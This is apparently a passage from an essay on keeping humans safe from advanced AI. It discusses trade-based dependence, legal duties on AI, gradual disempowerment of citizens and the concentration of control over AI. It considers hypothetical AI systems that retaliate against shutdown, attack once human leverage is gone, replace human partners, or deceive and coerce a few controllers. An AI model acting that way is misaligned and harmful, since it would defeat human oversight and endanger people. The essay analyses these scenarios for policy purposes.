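If trade protects people only while AI needs them, people could try to prolong that need. Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to AI's new rights. The law might forbid an AI to improve its abilities without human oversight, to buy weapons or political influence, or to get better at tasks that it values and people still do best. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or the right to trade. The penalty would depend on how far the violation moved the AI towards independence, even if it had harmed nobody yet. Penalties that are too heavy could also hurt cooperative systems, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

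People could also learn new skills that complement AI's. Salib and Goldstein think AIs might help pay for this, just as American companies invest in training workers overseas. But companies also close factories when machines become cheaper than workers, and an AI could likewise choose to replace its human partners instead of improving them. A third possibility is for people to keep the power to destroy something that matters more to AI than to them, such as the production of advanced chips. That would give AI a reason not to attack, though AI would still benefit from removing the threat if it could.

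Laws sometimes keep people employed in work that could be done without them. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949, and the ban outlasted nearly every other state's. The rule costs little and applies to every filling station in the state, so no station gains an advantage over its neighbours by complying less.

AI companies and countries compete across borders, and no single legislature can bind them all. Suppose one country requires human workers at every stage of chipmaking and power generation, and this slows its growth by one percentage point a year. After 20 years, a rival that started at the same size and had no such rule would have an economy about 22 percent larger. In a military contest, the delay might matter more than the lost growth. Each government could want AI to depend on people and still fear being the only one to require it.

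Salib and Goldstein accept that if we limit what AI may learn, people will lose some of the benefits of trading with it. Hospitals that wanted cheaper nursing and companies that wanted safer mining would have a reason to ask for exemptions, and many of their requests would be reasonable. Deliberate dependence would more likely end through thousands of these exemptions than through a decision to abandon it.

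The dependence also has to be real. If a law requires human approval for every repair to the power grid, but machines can make the repairs without it, an AI that ignores the law doesn't need the human. To make AI dependent, people would have to prevent AI anywhere from developing the ability it lacks, or stop anyone from building enough machines to use that ability. Either would take international inspection much like that needed for a ban on superintelligence. Governments might accept these restrictions more readily than a ban, because they could still have most of the benefits of AI. But if they could enforce them indefinitely, they could probably enforce limits on superintelligence too, which would put premise 1 in doubt.

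### When states no longer need their people

AI's need for humans protects people today, and so does the need that economies and governments have for them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions have served people partly because they couldn't function without them. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also influence these institutions directly by voting and choosing what to buy, but that influence is stronger when the institutions depend on people.

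Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in early 1918, during a war that required millions of them as soldiers and factory workers. Campaigners had demanded the change for decades, so need wasn't the only cause. But governments can more easily refuse people a say when the country can run without them. If AI did most of the work, governments could collect most of their revenue from the companies that owned it and would have more reason to listen to those companies than to citizens.

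This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each employer that replaces a worker or ministry that automates an office may be making a sensible choice. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. People with less money have less political influence, and a government they influence less is less likely to protect their income. People can also lose influence over culture if machines produce most of what they read and watch. In the earlier bargaining models' terms, people would lose leverage over *other people's* institutions before they had to bargain with any superintelligence.

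The argument is plausible, but need is not the only reason governments look after people. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Pensioners vote, their children care about them, and younger people expect to grow old. Oil money can free a government from depending on its taxpayers, but Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, remained democratic afterwards. Many other oil states have served their citizens less well. Norway's example suggests that institutions built while people are needed can outlast the need, at least for some decades.

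People might also remain more useful than Kulveit and colleagues fear. Salib and Goldstein point out that as farming and manufacturing became more efficient, they shrank as a share of the economy, and spending shifted to work where efficiency grew more slowly. If AI makes most goods cheap, the work that still requires people could become a larger share of the economy. In Restrepo's model, however, that share shrinks in the long run, because the income from computing keeps growing while the supply of human work doesn't. This argument therefore depends on whether enough valuable work remains that AI cannot do.

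Sienicki and Sienicki agree that people could lose power without a sudden disaster, but they ask for more evidence before calling the loss permanent. On their account, AI first takes over important decisions, then people lose meaningful influence, and finally every realistic way of regaining it disappears. Each step needs its own explanation. A country that automates its tax office has taken the first step, but it may still have elections, courts and the ability to replace the system.

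This objection limits how much the argument proves and shows what people would have to protect. A right to take decisions back is little use if nobody remembers how to make them, or if the government can ignore the request. AI advisers that worked honestly for voters could help them notice the danger early, but voters would still need a way to act on the advice, and the companies and ministries on the other side would have advisers too.

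### Which humans

So far, "human control" has meant control by humanity as a single party. Salib and Goldstein also treat humanity this way in their game, but they describe the present legal position more precisely. An AI belongs to a company, so by default the company's leaders decide what happens to it, backed by the state's power. If they shut down a slightly misaligned system, the company gets most of the benefit, but everyone else shares the danger that the system retaliates, despite having no part in the decision.

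A perfectly obedient AI would make this problem worse. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. The more reliably AI obeys, the less a ruler needs them. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machine soldiers trained to accept every lawful-looking command would not have refused.

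Mohseni's bargaining results also suggest that a small elite that controls what AI depends on can do well while everyone else falls below their old standard of living. Deliberately keeping AI dependent on people could produce such an elite. If the law kept AI dependent on 10,000 chip engineers, they and their employers would have leverage, but a bus driver would have none. The driver would gain only if the engineers used their position on everyone's behalf.

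Among the other proposals, contract rights would let an AI deal with anyone, so no single company would control all its work, but people with more to sell would still get better terms. Yamakawa's human groups would need AIs' trust, which gives AIs some influence over who speaks for humanity. AIs might reasonably distrust a group that wanted to shut them down, even if most people supported that group. Chakraborty's division of authority among developers, regulators, courts and the public addresses the danger most directly, but it offers little protection if the same few companies supply the AI they all rely on.

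The speakers in Tokyo argued that transparent government that spreads power widely would make society less vulnerable and so reduce AI's incentive to attack it. If ten people control everything, an AI has to persuade, deceive or coerce only those ten. Doing the same to thousands of officials in separate institutions, each able to refuse, would be much harder. But spreading authority would also make it slower to stop a dangerous system in an emergency, unless many people had the power to halt it and restarting it required broad agreement.

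The people best placed to set up such institutions would lose power to them. A company leader or president may believe that concentrated control is safe in their own hands, and may even be right about their intentions. But they too would lose their leverage over AI once it could replace whatever they controlled, and by then the rest of humanity might have no leverage left to help them.
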